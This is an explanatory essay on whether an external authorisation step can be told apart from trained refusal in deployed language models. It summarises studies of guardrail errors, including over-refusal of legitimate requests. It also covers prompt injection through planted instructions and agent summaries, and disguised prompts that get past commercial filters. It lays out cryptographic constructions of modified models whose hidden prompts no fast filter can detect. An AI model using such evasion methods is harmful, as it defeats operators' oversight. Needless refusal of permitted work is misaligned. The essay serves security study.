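# Can an authorisation step before generation be told apart from refusal training?

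## Where a refusal can come from in a deployed language model

When an assistant built on a large language model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain kinds of request. Many companies also run an *authorisation step*, a component outside the model that decides whether a request may proceed before the model generates anything. The two can look identical to the user, because both may end in a message that the assistant cannot help. Whether anyone can tell them apart, and by what evidence, matters to whoever pays for the authorisation step, audits it or relies on it.

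An employee in customer service asks the company's assistant to refund an order. Her manager has delegated to her the authority to approve refunds, so the refund is legitimate. A week later the manager revokes the delegation. The employee sends the same request again, word for word, and the refund is now forbidden. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a refund of this kind to introduce its tests of guardrails, which are safeguards around a model. Because the two messages are identical, a guardrail that gets both cases right must use information besides the message.

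### The path of the request

A deployment can stop the employee's request at up to five points before they receive an answer. Few deployments need all five, and the order varies a little.

A *permission check* compares facts about the requester and the operation with a stated rule, for instance that an employee may refund an order while she holds an active delegation. In the simplest case a *policy engine* does the comparing: ordinary software that evaluates a formal access rule and returns the same answer for the same inputs. The company's administrators can rewrite the rule, and the manager changes the facts by revoking the delegation. Neither of them touches the model. (Some AI companies apply the same idea to whole accounts and open sensitive capabilities only to vetted customers.)

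*Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes such a check for AI agents, meaning models that act through other software. Its rules are deliberately simple, with no loops, recursion or references to outside state, so evaluation always ends, typically after three to eight rules. A rule of this kind cannot look up the revocation, so that fact has to arrive with the request. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) points out more generally that a deterministic check must make the same decision under two policies if it receives identical information in both. Given an outdated record, the permission check would approve the second refund just as it would the first.

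A *content check* judges the text of the request, usually with a trained classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Often the classifier is a *guard model*, a separate language model trained or prompted to label requests or answers as allowed or not. To make one, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, took public collections of conversations already labelled for harm, had a large model write a reason for each label, discarded the poor reasons, and fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters to give a reason and then a label. Training on about 5,000 examples worked as well as training on a full collection. So an operator with modest resources can build or replace a content check without access to the main model. If the classifier returns a score, the operator also sets the score above which the software blocks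 the message.

The two refund requests contain the same words, so a content check that reads only those words treats them the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows formally that identical visible text can require opposite decisions under different policies, so no classifier that sees only the text can be right in both cases. A classifier that also sees the governing policy can be right in both, but it is then performing at least part of a permission check.

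The message then enters the model's context window, the text that the model processes when it produces an answer. The system prompt, which the operator writes, comes before the message. A *system-prompt policy* is the set of rules in the system prompt that the operator asks the model to follow. The operator changes the policy by editing that text. The policy and the request both reach the model as text in the context window, and no other software makes the model comply with the policy.

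The wording of such a policy can strongly affect what a model refuses. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, on voice commands for a car and varied only the guidance in the prompt. Under general safety advice, the model executed none of the 161 commands it should have held back, but it also refused all 41 it should have carried out. Under structured authorisation rules, it wrongly executed 6 of the 161 and refused 17 of the 41. Because the model is so small, these rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but they do show that an operator can change which commands a model refuses without changing its weights. In the refund case, even a well-worded policy helps only if the company's software also writes the current state of the delegation into the context.

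*Trained refusal* is the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers produce it by safety fine-tuning. They train the model to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights further towards answers that people or automated judges prefer. Some researchers argue, based on the model's internal activations, that after this training a refusal is determined before the first word of the answer appears. Changing the tendency requires retraining the weights, which only the developer can do or, for models with public weights, anyone with the hardware. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the result as basic, generic safety and argue that most production applications need a further layer. They work at NVIDIA, which distributes guardrail software, but the refund example supports them on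 this point. Training ended before the manager revoked the delegation, so the weights contain no record of it. A model may well have learned to be careful about authority in general, but information about this revocation has to come from the context.

An *output filter* checks the model's answer during or after generation. A guard model that screens prompts can also do this job, and Sreedhar and colleagues score theirs on both prompts and responses. Xiao tested a public classifier that compares an agent's outgoing e-mail with the records the agent has retrieved, in order to catch planted instructions that spread from one agent to the next. At its default threshold, the filter missed 8 of the 19 replies that went on to steer two later agents, and it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Xiao then set the threshold high enough that no legitimate reply in a calibration set triggered an alarm.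 On fresh replies, false alarms fell to 15, but the filter caught only one of the 19.

A refund complicates this order because it is an action. An assistant acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured instruction that other software carries out, and many designs check permission at that point. *MasDrift* (2026), for example, checks each call as the agent makes it and either allows it, requires confirmation or denies it. The model has already generated something by then, so this is not strictly an authorisation step before generation, although it stops the refund just as well. Jing and colleagues also test checks that stand between a model and an action. Findings from such checks about what a checker needs to read should also hold for a check in front of the model, but they cannot show what happens when the model never sees the request.

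### Deciding, enforcing and the reference monitor

Engineers worked on permission checks for decades before language models existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the classic requirements for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat he had in mind was a malicious user with legitimate access. His panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which validates every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three conditions:

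- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism has defeated it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, which broke the condition that the monitor always be invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system also failed the condition on tampering, since a number of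 penetration exercises had already succeeded.

A policy engine with eight short rules might meet this standard. A language model with billions of weights does not, and neither does an eight-billion-parameter guard model, even if it is completely separate from the model it guards. Separation makes it easier to ensure that a content check always runs, but it does not make the check verifiable.

Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes the system has positively identified every user. If a stranger is logged in as an employee with an active delegation, even a flawless monitor will approve the refund.

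Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, separates the mechanism that represents what each user may do from the control that holds running programs to those permissions, and expects the authorisations to change frequently. Later standards assign deciding and enforcing to separate components. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a *policy decision point* evaluates the policy and returns a decision, while a *policy enforcement point* requests the decision and carries it out. For the refund, the software in front of the assistant would act as the enforcement point. It would pass on the request, another component would fetch the missing facts, such as the state of the delegation, and the decision point would evaluate the rule. The enforcement point would then let the request through or stop it.

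*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the exchange between the two. The request specifies a subject (the employee), an action (the refund), a resource (the order) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The answer is true or false, and if it is false, the request "MUST NOT be permitted to go forward". The exchange need not include the employee's own wording.

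Because decision and enforcement are separate, a count of refusals can include requests that were blocked without a decision to deny them. A decision point blocks nothing by itself, so if a developer forgets to consult it, the refund goes through, whereas an enforcement point can block a request without any decision. Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, review 160 requests in a structured format, half of them forbidden. No forbidden operation went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The other 58 stopped because it had returned no usable decision. The same fault blocked legitimate requests, and only ten of those 80 went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 legitimate requests went ahead and still no forbidden operation went through.

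### Counting the two kinds of error

A *false permit* is a forbidden request that the system allows. A *false denial* is a legitimate request that it blocks or refuses. Jing and colleagues built their test to expose both errors. Each scenario presents the same operation four times with different evidence of authority. The request is legitimate in two cases and forbidden in the other two, so a checker that ignores the evidence gets half of them wrong. The counts below are for Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a fixed list of harmful content categories.

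| | Allowed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **80 legitimate requests** | 80 | 0 (false denials) |
| **80 forbidden requests** | 72 (false permits) | 8 |

This would look like a perfect safeguard to someone who read only the upper row. The car assistant under general safety advice has the opposite profile, with no false permits and only false denials. The table doesn't measure how well Qwen3Guard, which the researchers included as a control, detects harmful content, because a refund is not harmful content whether or not the delegation is active.

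### Three meanings of "distinguish"

An authorisation step can differ from refusal training by being a separate component of the system. An engineer can check whether such a component exists by inspecting the architecture; transcripts are less reliable evidence. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes a model trained on inputs that carry permission labels, so that it writes out its reasoning about permission before it answers. Its output looks like a check followed by an answer, but there is no component outside the model, so its refusals are trained refusals.

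It can also mean that some request gets a different outcome from a system with the step than from one without it. The refund pair is a good test of this because it keeps the wording fixed and changes only the authority. If the outcome reliably follows the delegation, something in the system must be reading the delegation. Behaviour alone does not show whether that is a policy engine or the model itself, following a system-prompt policy with the delegation record pasted in underneath.

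The meaning that matters most to a buyer is *marginal contribution*, the change in false permits and false denials when one safeguard is added to a system that already has the others. A component can be separate from the model, and behave differently when tested alone, yet contribute nothing if the model would have refused the same requests anyway. It can also make the system worse. On a further set of 1,215 requests, drawn from public examples for two policy engines, Jing and colleagues found that the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B made one false permit and ten false denials as the only reviewer. They then required GPT-OSS Safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI, to agree before a request could pass. This removed the false permit, but the guard model also vetoed 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had let through. Nobody could have predicted either effect from Safeguard's accuracy on its own,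 which was 84.2% on the same requests.

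## The argument over whether the two differ in kind

Training a model to refuse and putting an authorisation check in front of it may do the same job. If so, the choice between them depends on cost and convenience, and a buyer has no reason to insist on a separate component. The opposing view is that an authorisation step can do something that refusal training cannot, however good the training. Which view is right depends largely on what information the step uses.

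### The case for no real difference

A content check that reads only the user's message maps text to a decision, allow or deny. If the check denies a message, the system returns a standard refusal; otherwise, it returns the model's answer. The whole system therefore maps text to text, as a language model does. (Strictly, a language model assigns probabilities to answers, but the argument works the same way.) A developer could collect the system's answers, refusals included, and train a single model to imitate them. An observer who sees only messages and answers has a finite list of pairs that either design could have produced, so no number of observed refusals proves that a separate check exists.

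Researchers already train models in roughly this way. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for moving instructions out of the prompt and into the weights. A teacher model sees the instructions while a student model answers without them. At each step of the student's answer, training moves its probabilities for the next piece of text closer to the teacher's. If the instructions forbade refunds above £500, a student that had learned them would refuse such refunds even with no mention of the limit in its prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) sets the same goal for long policy documents, that the model should produce equivalent outputs with or without them. Both methods train a model to imitate one that has read a prompt, and a classifier's yes or no is presumably easier to imitate.

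The imitation will have flaws, and a tester may find a message on which the student responds differently from its teacher. But a strange refusal of a strange message would not show whether it came from refusal training or a content check, since content checks are usually trained models too and could just as well have such quirks.

Knowing a system's architecture can settle questions that its outputs leave open. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures what share of the refusals credited to a guardrail the guardrail actually causes. Two of the guards it tested read only text, and they always returned "do not block" on image inputs. That output alone could not show whether a guard had ignored the image or never received it. The researchers knew the guards never received the images because they ran the guards themselves, and their own software dropped each image before calling the guard. They don't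 claim to know this about a guard that another company runs and the deployer cannot inspect.

All of this concerns only what an observer can infer from past refusals. The check can still matter, because two systems that have so far refused exactly the same requests can start to differ once a manager revokes a delegation, a developer retrains the model or an administrator edits the rule.

### Facts that are not in the message

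The strongest premise in the case for a difference is that a permission check can use facts absent from the prompt. A checker that sees only the words of the two refund requests, and always answers them the same way, must get one of them wrong. Xiao proves that answering at random does no better on average. Suppose that the checker allows the request with probability *p*. It is then right with probability *p* while the delegation is active and with probability 1 − *p* after the revocation. On an equal mix of the two, its expected accuracy is

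½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

When two requests have identical words but only one is permitted, a system that sees only the words will allow each with the same probability, *p*. Its false-permit rate on such pairs is *p* and its false-denial rate is 1 − *p*, so its expected accuracy is 50% whatever the value of *p*. This applies equally to a guard model, a trained refusal and a person reading the message. Training can only change *p*, so making a model more cautious about refunds reduces false permits but increases false denials by the same amount. With 100 pairs and *p* at 0.9, about 90 forbidden refunds will go through and 10 legitimate ones will be stopped.

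Xiao also built 64 such pairs, in which an assistant proposes to share a contact's details. Within each pair, the task, record and proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, and only an external policy differed. Giving the same answer every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while consulting the policy was right in all 128. This result illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate how well any real detector performs.

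Text-only checks can still be accurate on ordinary traffic despite the bound. If 95 of every 100 refund requests are legitimate, a model that allows everything is right 95% of the time, even though it allows every forbidden refund. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss those errors.

*Deny Without Disabling* reports a similar failure in multi-agent systems. The researchers gave the agents two values of the same sensitive class and format, and permitted the use of only one. A reviewer that knew only the class usually withheld the forbidden value, but never while also keeping the permitted one available. With a single value to protect, control built on content detectors had looked good, because it blocked the observed disclosures and still supplied nearly everything that was permitted.

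A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model processes a request, may detect that the request is risky. But whether the person has authority depends on facts outside the model, and the activations can reflect those facts only if something in the input does. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives the example of a malicious program that one person analyses during an authorised incident response and another adapts for unauthorised deployment. The two requests can share their technical vocabulary and still require opposite decisions.

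The same logic limits a check that runs before generation. *CAGE* (2026) considers actions whose safety depends on a record that a tool returns during the task, and proves that a rule which does not inspect the record cannot be right in both the safe and the unsafe case. Suppose the company allows one refund per order, and the assistant learns of an earlier refund only when it opens the order. A permission check that ran beforehand, without fetching the order, could not tell whether a refund had already been made any better than a content check could. *CAGE* therefore puts the decision after the record comes back.

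### Weights, bypasses and readable rules

Another premise is that the check stays the same when the model's weights change. This is true of a policy engine. XSOC Corp's *Response to Consultation* relies on this premise in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The company wants banks to classify safety behaviour in the weights of open or fine-tunable models as "non-durable", because anyone with access to the weights can remove it at bounded cost. XSOC sells the kind of controls it recommends, so its submission should be treated as a position rather than evidence. Citing a formal result about input checkers, the company concedes that no single control catches every attack.

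However, an outside check survives a change of weights only while the operator also controls where the model runs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine without the check.

Guard models also have their own weights. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies how vulnerable these models are to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned WildGuard, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard on 2,000 random examples of ordinary instruction-following, to simulate a company adapting a guard to its own field without hostile intent. So retraining the main model leaves a content check unchanged, but the operator cannot assume that the check will behave the same after it is retrained itself.

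An operator can also require the check on every request. EmpowerID's *LLM Gateway* describes authorisation as deciding whether the model should run at all, and a white paper by EmpowerID (2026) adds that a denied request never reaches the model's provider. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product. The gateway identifies the requester, infers the request's intent from the prompt, and sends both to a policy decision point. The rule applied there may be deterministic, but one of its inputs is a guess about intent, and if that guess is wrong, the rule will be applied to the wrong category.

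Trained refusal has an advantage here that its critics tend to overlook. It is part of the model's weights, so it is present in every call to the model, whereas a program with a direct key to the model can bypass a gateway. An operator who buys a gateway therefore still has work to do to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

Once the outside check runs, its decision is binding. *The Authorization Gap*, an essay in favour of a separate layer, objects that a model's refusal is a probabilistic judgment that nothing in the architecture guarantees. Its evidence is two exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Only one called for a refusal, and Claude refused, correctly by the essay's own account. Two exchanges cannot show how often the model would fail. Randomness is also a smaller problem than sensitivity to wording. An operator can turn off most of the randomness,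 so that the same text gets the same answer, right or wrong, but a slightly different text may still get a different answer. *CAGE* describes a gate that reads only a validated record and never the text that an attacker can influence, so no wording can change its decision. The attacker's text can still lead the model to propose the wrong action for the gate to judge, and *CAGE* reports a residual of 0.31 for that error.

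The remaining premise is that people can read, edit and log the rule. An administrator can read and change a line that permits refunds during an active delegation, but nobody can find the corresponding line in a model's weights. A system-prompt policy is just as easy to read and edit, though, so this premise distinguishes a permission check from trained refusal more clearly than from a prompt. The difference from a prompt is in logging. A policy engine can record the condition that failed, while a model can only write an explanation, which may not describe what produced the refusal. A guard model has the same limitation.

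### Writing the permission into the prompt

Defenders of the no-difference view have a good reply to the 50% bound, which is that a model can be given more than the employee's own words. If the company's software looks up the delegation and writes "revoked on 3 March" into the context, the two inputs differ and the bound no longer applies. A model can then decide well in practice, since two of the model reviewers that Jing and colleagues supplied with policy and evidence judged all 160 requests correctly. The bound therefore shows that the deciding fact has to be supplied, which leaves open whether the decision has to happen outside the model.

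The difficulty then is knowing who vouches for the text in the prompt. An employee can type that her manager renewed the delegation this morning, and the model receives her claim as text alongside the real record. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious way for the same confusion to arise. They studied authorisers such as Progent, which use the user's request to list what an agent may do. When a session grows too long, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier turns. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a user message, which the authoriser reads as the user's own words.

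In their leading example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because a question about spending doesn't authorise one. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, the authoriser treats the summary as the user's wishes and permits one transfer, to the attacker's account. Every component did its job, but the authoriser attributed its input to the wrong source.

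The strongest summarising models marked planted instructions, which are conspicuous, as suspect, but they rarely marked planted data. In one test, the user had specified a payee and later asked to pay the rent, while an attacker's notice gave a different account number as a plain fact. Permissions derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

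Fei and colleagues prove a general limit that contains the 50% bound as a special case. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that an authoriser accepts a value from a record that a legitimate source wrote, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from a record that an attacker wrote. If the authoriser sees text without knowing who wrote which part, then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV.

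The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. On an equal mix of genuine and forged records, accuracy is ½ + ½(*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>), which cannot exceed ½ + ½TV. A forger who imitates the format and typical values of real records, even without copying any of them word for word, reduces TV to zero and accuracy to 50%.

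Their remedy is to authenticate the user's text. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival, keeps the messages unchanged and separate from the summary, and verifies that the list is complete and in order before the authoriser reads it. If verification fails, the authoriser permits nothing. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker action succeeded, although the agent still read the summary. An attacker can still block the session by corrupting the list. If the user relies on a document for the account number, the tags on her messages don't help, because someone has to authenticate the document's source.

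So the reply works only if trustworthy software outside the model at least authenticates the permission record. Whether the model can then make the decision itself depends on how reliably it follows an authentic record. The small car assistant still carried out a few forbidden commands under structured rules. Better models will do better, and developers can also train models to respect permissions, but testers still have to measure how often a model complies, using only the attacks they thought of. Whether a policy engine follows its own rule is a question of ordinary software correctness, which engineers have better tools to verify.

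### Proposals for a separate judge

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, rejects the equivalence argument. He argues that even if a system judged its own outputs flawlessly, this would not count as governance, because nobody outside the system could verify the judgment. He also holds that the function that judges must sit outside the function that reasons, because if a model drifts, its standards drift too. His proposed layer examines prompts before the system receives them and outputs before they reach the user.

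His requirement is much stricter than an engineer's. The layer must answer to someone other than the company that operates the AI system, and that company must not build or host the layer, so a firm's own policy engine would not qualify. He also excludes models that people run locally.

Sawaf's examples of courts, auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators give good reasons for wanting an outside judge, but they do not show that such a judge makes fewer mistakes, or different ones. He allows that self-evaluation could be reliable if the evaluator's failures were independent of the system's, but separating the two does not guarantee independence either. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same forbidden request even if rival companies run them. Sawaf leaves empirical evaluation to later work, so his argument bears on who should be trusted to judge but does not settle how much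 the authorisation layer adds.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, focuses more on the form of the rule than on who judges. His "Right-to-Act" protocol lists yes-or-no conditions and lets an action proceed only if all of them hold. In the refund case, a revoked delegation would stop the refund no matter how small the amount or how good the employee's record. Lavi contrasts this with systems that add up weighted signals and act when the total passes a threshold, so strong signals can outweigh a missing requirement. His example is an AI system that proposes to suspend a user's account because of a high risk score, although nobody has verified the context. The protocol would escalate the case or ask for more information.

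Lavi offers a theorem that scoring systems are not equivalent to his protocol. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold when a condition is missing, which is not true of every scoring system. If three yes-or-no conditions each have a weight of one and the threshold is three, the score passes only when all three hold. Lavi anticipates this by calling such a system a hard-constraint system in disguise, which makes the theorem close to true by definition. The theorem is sensible design advice, but it does not show that a trained model cannot learn to treat a condition as absolute. The protocol also acts after the AI has made its decision and before anything executes, so it is not a step before generation.

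*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a hybrid. Wybitul is concerned with questions that may be innocent or dangerous depending on who asks, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. He argues that safety-trained models infer this context from what the user writes, and users can lie. He proposes that developers train a small expert module inside the model on advanced virology alone, together with a gate that switches the module on when the topic comes up. When the gate opens, a mechanism outside the model checks whether the user has verified credentials, such as an affiliation with a research institution, and halts the answer if not.

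In the hybrid, the model recognises the topic, which it can probably do better than a smaller external classifier, and an outside record establishes who is asking. The hybrid acts during generation, and each half has a weakness. Retraining could stop the gate from opening, in which case nobody checks the credentials. Credentials also don't show why someone is asking. If a verified virologist sends the same question for a good reason on one day and a bad one on another, the credential check receives two identical requests, and the 50% bound applies again. Wybitul presents the design as theoretical, and the gated modules still need testing in large models.

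One objection to all three proposals is that separation moves the hard question of what to allow without answering it. *The Authorization Gap* argues for a separate layer but concedes that someone must still choose what it permits. The benefit is that accountable people would make that choice openly and on the record. Lavi leaves the content of his conditions to each field, and Wybitul leaves his risk categories and levels of verification to future work.

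The strength of this objection depends on the request. For a refund, the company has mostly answered the question in its policy and record of delegations, though some cases are still unclear. Three experts in security and access control labelled the 200 cases that Jing and colleagues wrote, with the policy and evidence for each case in front of them. All three agreed on 186, and discussion of the other 14 overturned three majority verdicts. For a borderline virology question from an anonymous user, there may be no record to consult. The separate component then has to judge the text, as the model would have done, and the best premise for a difference in kind no longer holds.

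### Five tests and what each side predicts

The two views lead to different predictions when only one part of the system changes. In the table, the predictions for the no-difference view are for a well-trained model whose context contains whatever facts a check would have. Those for the opposing view are for a policy engine that sits in front of the model and has an up-to-date record of permissions. A content check that reads only the message would behave like the policy engine in some rows and like a trained refusal in others. When the permission changes but the words stay the same, a system that reads only the words can't detect the change, so we know its score is limited without running an experiment. The other predictions need to be tested.

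| Test | If there is no real difference | If there is a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the weights** | A competently retrained model goes on refusing the same requests, so outcomes match those of a system with a check. | The check blocks exactly what it blocked before. Trained refusals shift, perhaps even after fine-tuning that had nothing to do with safety. |
| **Change the rule** | A new system prompt or further training brings the model into line about as well as an edit to the check. | The check applies the new rule from the next request. The model follows it less reliably, or keeps to the old one until someone retrains it. |
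| **Change the permission but not the words** | With the current record in its context, the model gets both refund requests right. | The check follows the record. A system that sees only the words scores 50% on matched pairs, and one that sees unauthenticated records remains open to forgery. |
| **Change the words but not the permission** | A well-trained model gives the same decision however the employee phrases the request. | The check's decision stays the same, provided that it does not infer the operation from the wording. Trained refusals vary with the phrasing. |
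| **Remove the step** | Almost nothing changes, because the model already refuses what the step was blocking. | Some forbidden requests now succeed, and some legitimate ones that the step blocked by mistake may succeed too. |

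## What theory proves about filters outside the model

The 50% bound applies when the message lacks the deciding fact. Cryptographers have proved a different limit for messages that contain everything needed to recognise them as harmful, but in a form that a content check cannot decode in the time available. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models an operator does not trust, the operator cannot build an efficient filter.

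### A prompt that takes too long to decode

Their main result, Theorem 1, involves four programs:

- The innocent prompt generator, *G*, writes ordinary prompts that lead to no harmful answers. It must have high entropy, which means that it can write a great many different prompts.
- The adversarial prompt generator, *G*′, takes a harmful prompt *m* and writes a disguised version of it. It runs about as fast as *G*.
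- The model, *M*′, is a modified version of an ordinary model *M*. It needs time of order *t* to produce each token, a word or piece of a word.
- The filter, *F*, reads a prompt and blocks it or lets it through. Its developers may send the model test prompts while they train the filter, but the filter cannot see the model's weights, and it must run significantly faster than the model.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, give a formal version. It assumes that harmful prompts are a small fraction of all possible prompts. Then for every such *G* and *M* there exist a *G*′ and an *M*′ that meet three conditions:

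- *M*′(*G*′(*m*)) ≈ *M*(*m*). The modified model answers the disguised prompt as the original would answer the harmful prompt itself.
- *M*′(*z*) = *M*(*z*) for nearly every prompt *z* from *G*. Ordinary users notice nothing.
- Pr[*F* blocks *G*′(*m*)] ≈ Pr[*F* blocks *G*] for every filter *F* whose running time is well below *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1.

If the filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it therefore blocks about 1% of the disguised ones. As with the refund pairs, the operator can block more disguised prompts only by accepting a similar increase in false denials. In the refund case, however, no amount of computing would have helped.

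The last condition depends on the assumption that *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that its writer can produce quickly but that nobody else can open without performing a set number of steps in sequence. The classic design, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. For example, if the writer multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, the solver starts with 2 and squares it five times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4, which is the key. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. The writer, who knows the primes, can replace 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Then 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33.

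The shortcut saves nothing here, but it matters a great deal for large puzzles. Suppose that a puzzle takes a billion squarings and uses a product of primes about 600 digits long. The writer needs only a few thousand multiplications. A model that can afford a billion steps per token can open the puzzle, but a filter limited to a million steps gets through a thousandth of the work, and the assumption is that it then knows nothing useful about the key. Extra processors do not help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. (These figures are only an illustration. The theorem describes how running times grow and does not fix ε, so it gives no safe size for a real filter.)

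A filter might still flag a prompt that contains a long random number. Language models choose each token partly at random, and *G*′ uses this to hide the number. It writes a prompt as *G* would, but with the locked message as the source of randomness, so the prompt reads like any other. *M*′ is built with knowledge of how *G* works, so it can recover the random number from the text, open the puzzle and answer the hidden prompt. When it does the same with an innocent prompt, it almost never finds a harmful one inside, so it answers as *M* would.

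### Stronger filters and output filters

Theorem 1 leaves open whether a slower filter would succeed. Theorems 2 and 3 rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. In Theorem 2, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In Theorem 3, the model has a public key that is also available to the filter.

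Theorem 4 states that every model *M* has a modified version whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient output filter can tell those answers from *M*'s, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof hides a puzzle in the answer and defines harm by the puzzle's contents, so it constructs the standard of harm together with the modified model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result in a more general framework. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

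### Does judgment have to sit inside the model?

Ball and colleagues argue from these results that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". Quanta Magazine went further in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), writing that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

The theorem starts from an honest model and proves that someone could build a malicious version that no fast filter can protect. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, this does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to attack. Ball and colleagues call the constructed models contrived, but reply that security flaws which looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but an operator can't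 use it to estimate how likely such a model is.

Quanta Magazine describes a practical attack that is more relevant to ordinary models. Without using real cryptography, researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial systems with a simple disguise that the model could undo and the filter could not. So attackers can exploit a filter that is less capable than its model, although a developer might well train the filter to recognise that particular disguise.

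The slogan also relies on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model, while an untrustworthy filter would itself need to be aligned. But the theorem compares running times, which don't measure general ability. A few lines of code can perform a billion squarings and still be unable to do an assistant's work. A filter that only answers "allow" or "deny" also needs less trust than a model that can write dangerous instructions. Still, giving the filter more time doesn't guarantee that it will work, since attackers could design prompts to fool the stronger filter.

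Theorem 1 covers only filters that cannot read the model's internal activations. A separate component could read them, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such detectors on the grounds that external guards miss the information inside the model. These detectors are still separate from the model, so the theorem cannot show that the model itself must do the judging.

The best support for the slogan is the condition that *M*′ answers the disguised prompt as *M* would answer the plain one. If *M* had been trained to refuse *m*, *M*′ would refuse it too. Trained refusal acts on the request after the model has decoded it, whereas the content check receives only the disguised prompt. The two therefore do differ, and here the difference favours training. But trained refusal doesn't protect against a developer who can build *M*′, because that developer could also remove the refusals.

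Trained refusal also has limits. *TRAP* (2026) proves that neither system-prompt instructions nor instruction tuning can reduce to zero the probability that a model leaks private information from its context, because a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. The probability of a leak may still be far too small to matter, and the proof does not apply if the operator's software discards the least likely tokens, as many systems do.

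Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the argument to a trained model with a filter around it. They argue that training makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power may miss some of those that remain. In their experiments, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers until it levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can also appear in refusals, so some of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

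*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite prompts. It assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites and that safe prompts pass through unchanged. Safe prompts can come ever closer to the threshold of harm, so by continuity a prompt exactly at the threshold also passes through unchanged, and the defence cannot make every output strictly safe. An authorisation step can allow one prompt and block a very similar one, so it does not have to be continuous. The paper excludes blocklists and classifiers of this kind from its result for that reason.

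### Rules about meaning and rules about actions

The theorems of Ball and colleagues show limits on filters that lack time or a key. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that even a filter with unlimited time cannot always judge text by its meaning. Language models read and write programs, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. For example, a program that carries out a long calculation and then deletes a company's files does harm only if the calculation ends, and no general method can predict whether it will.

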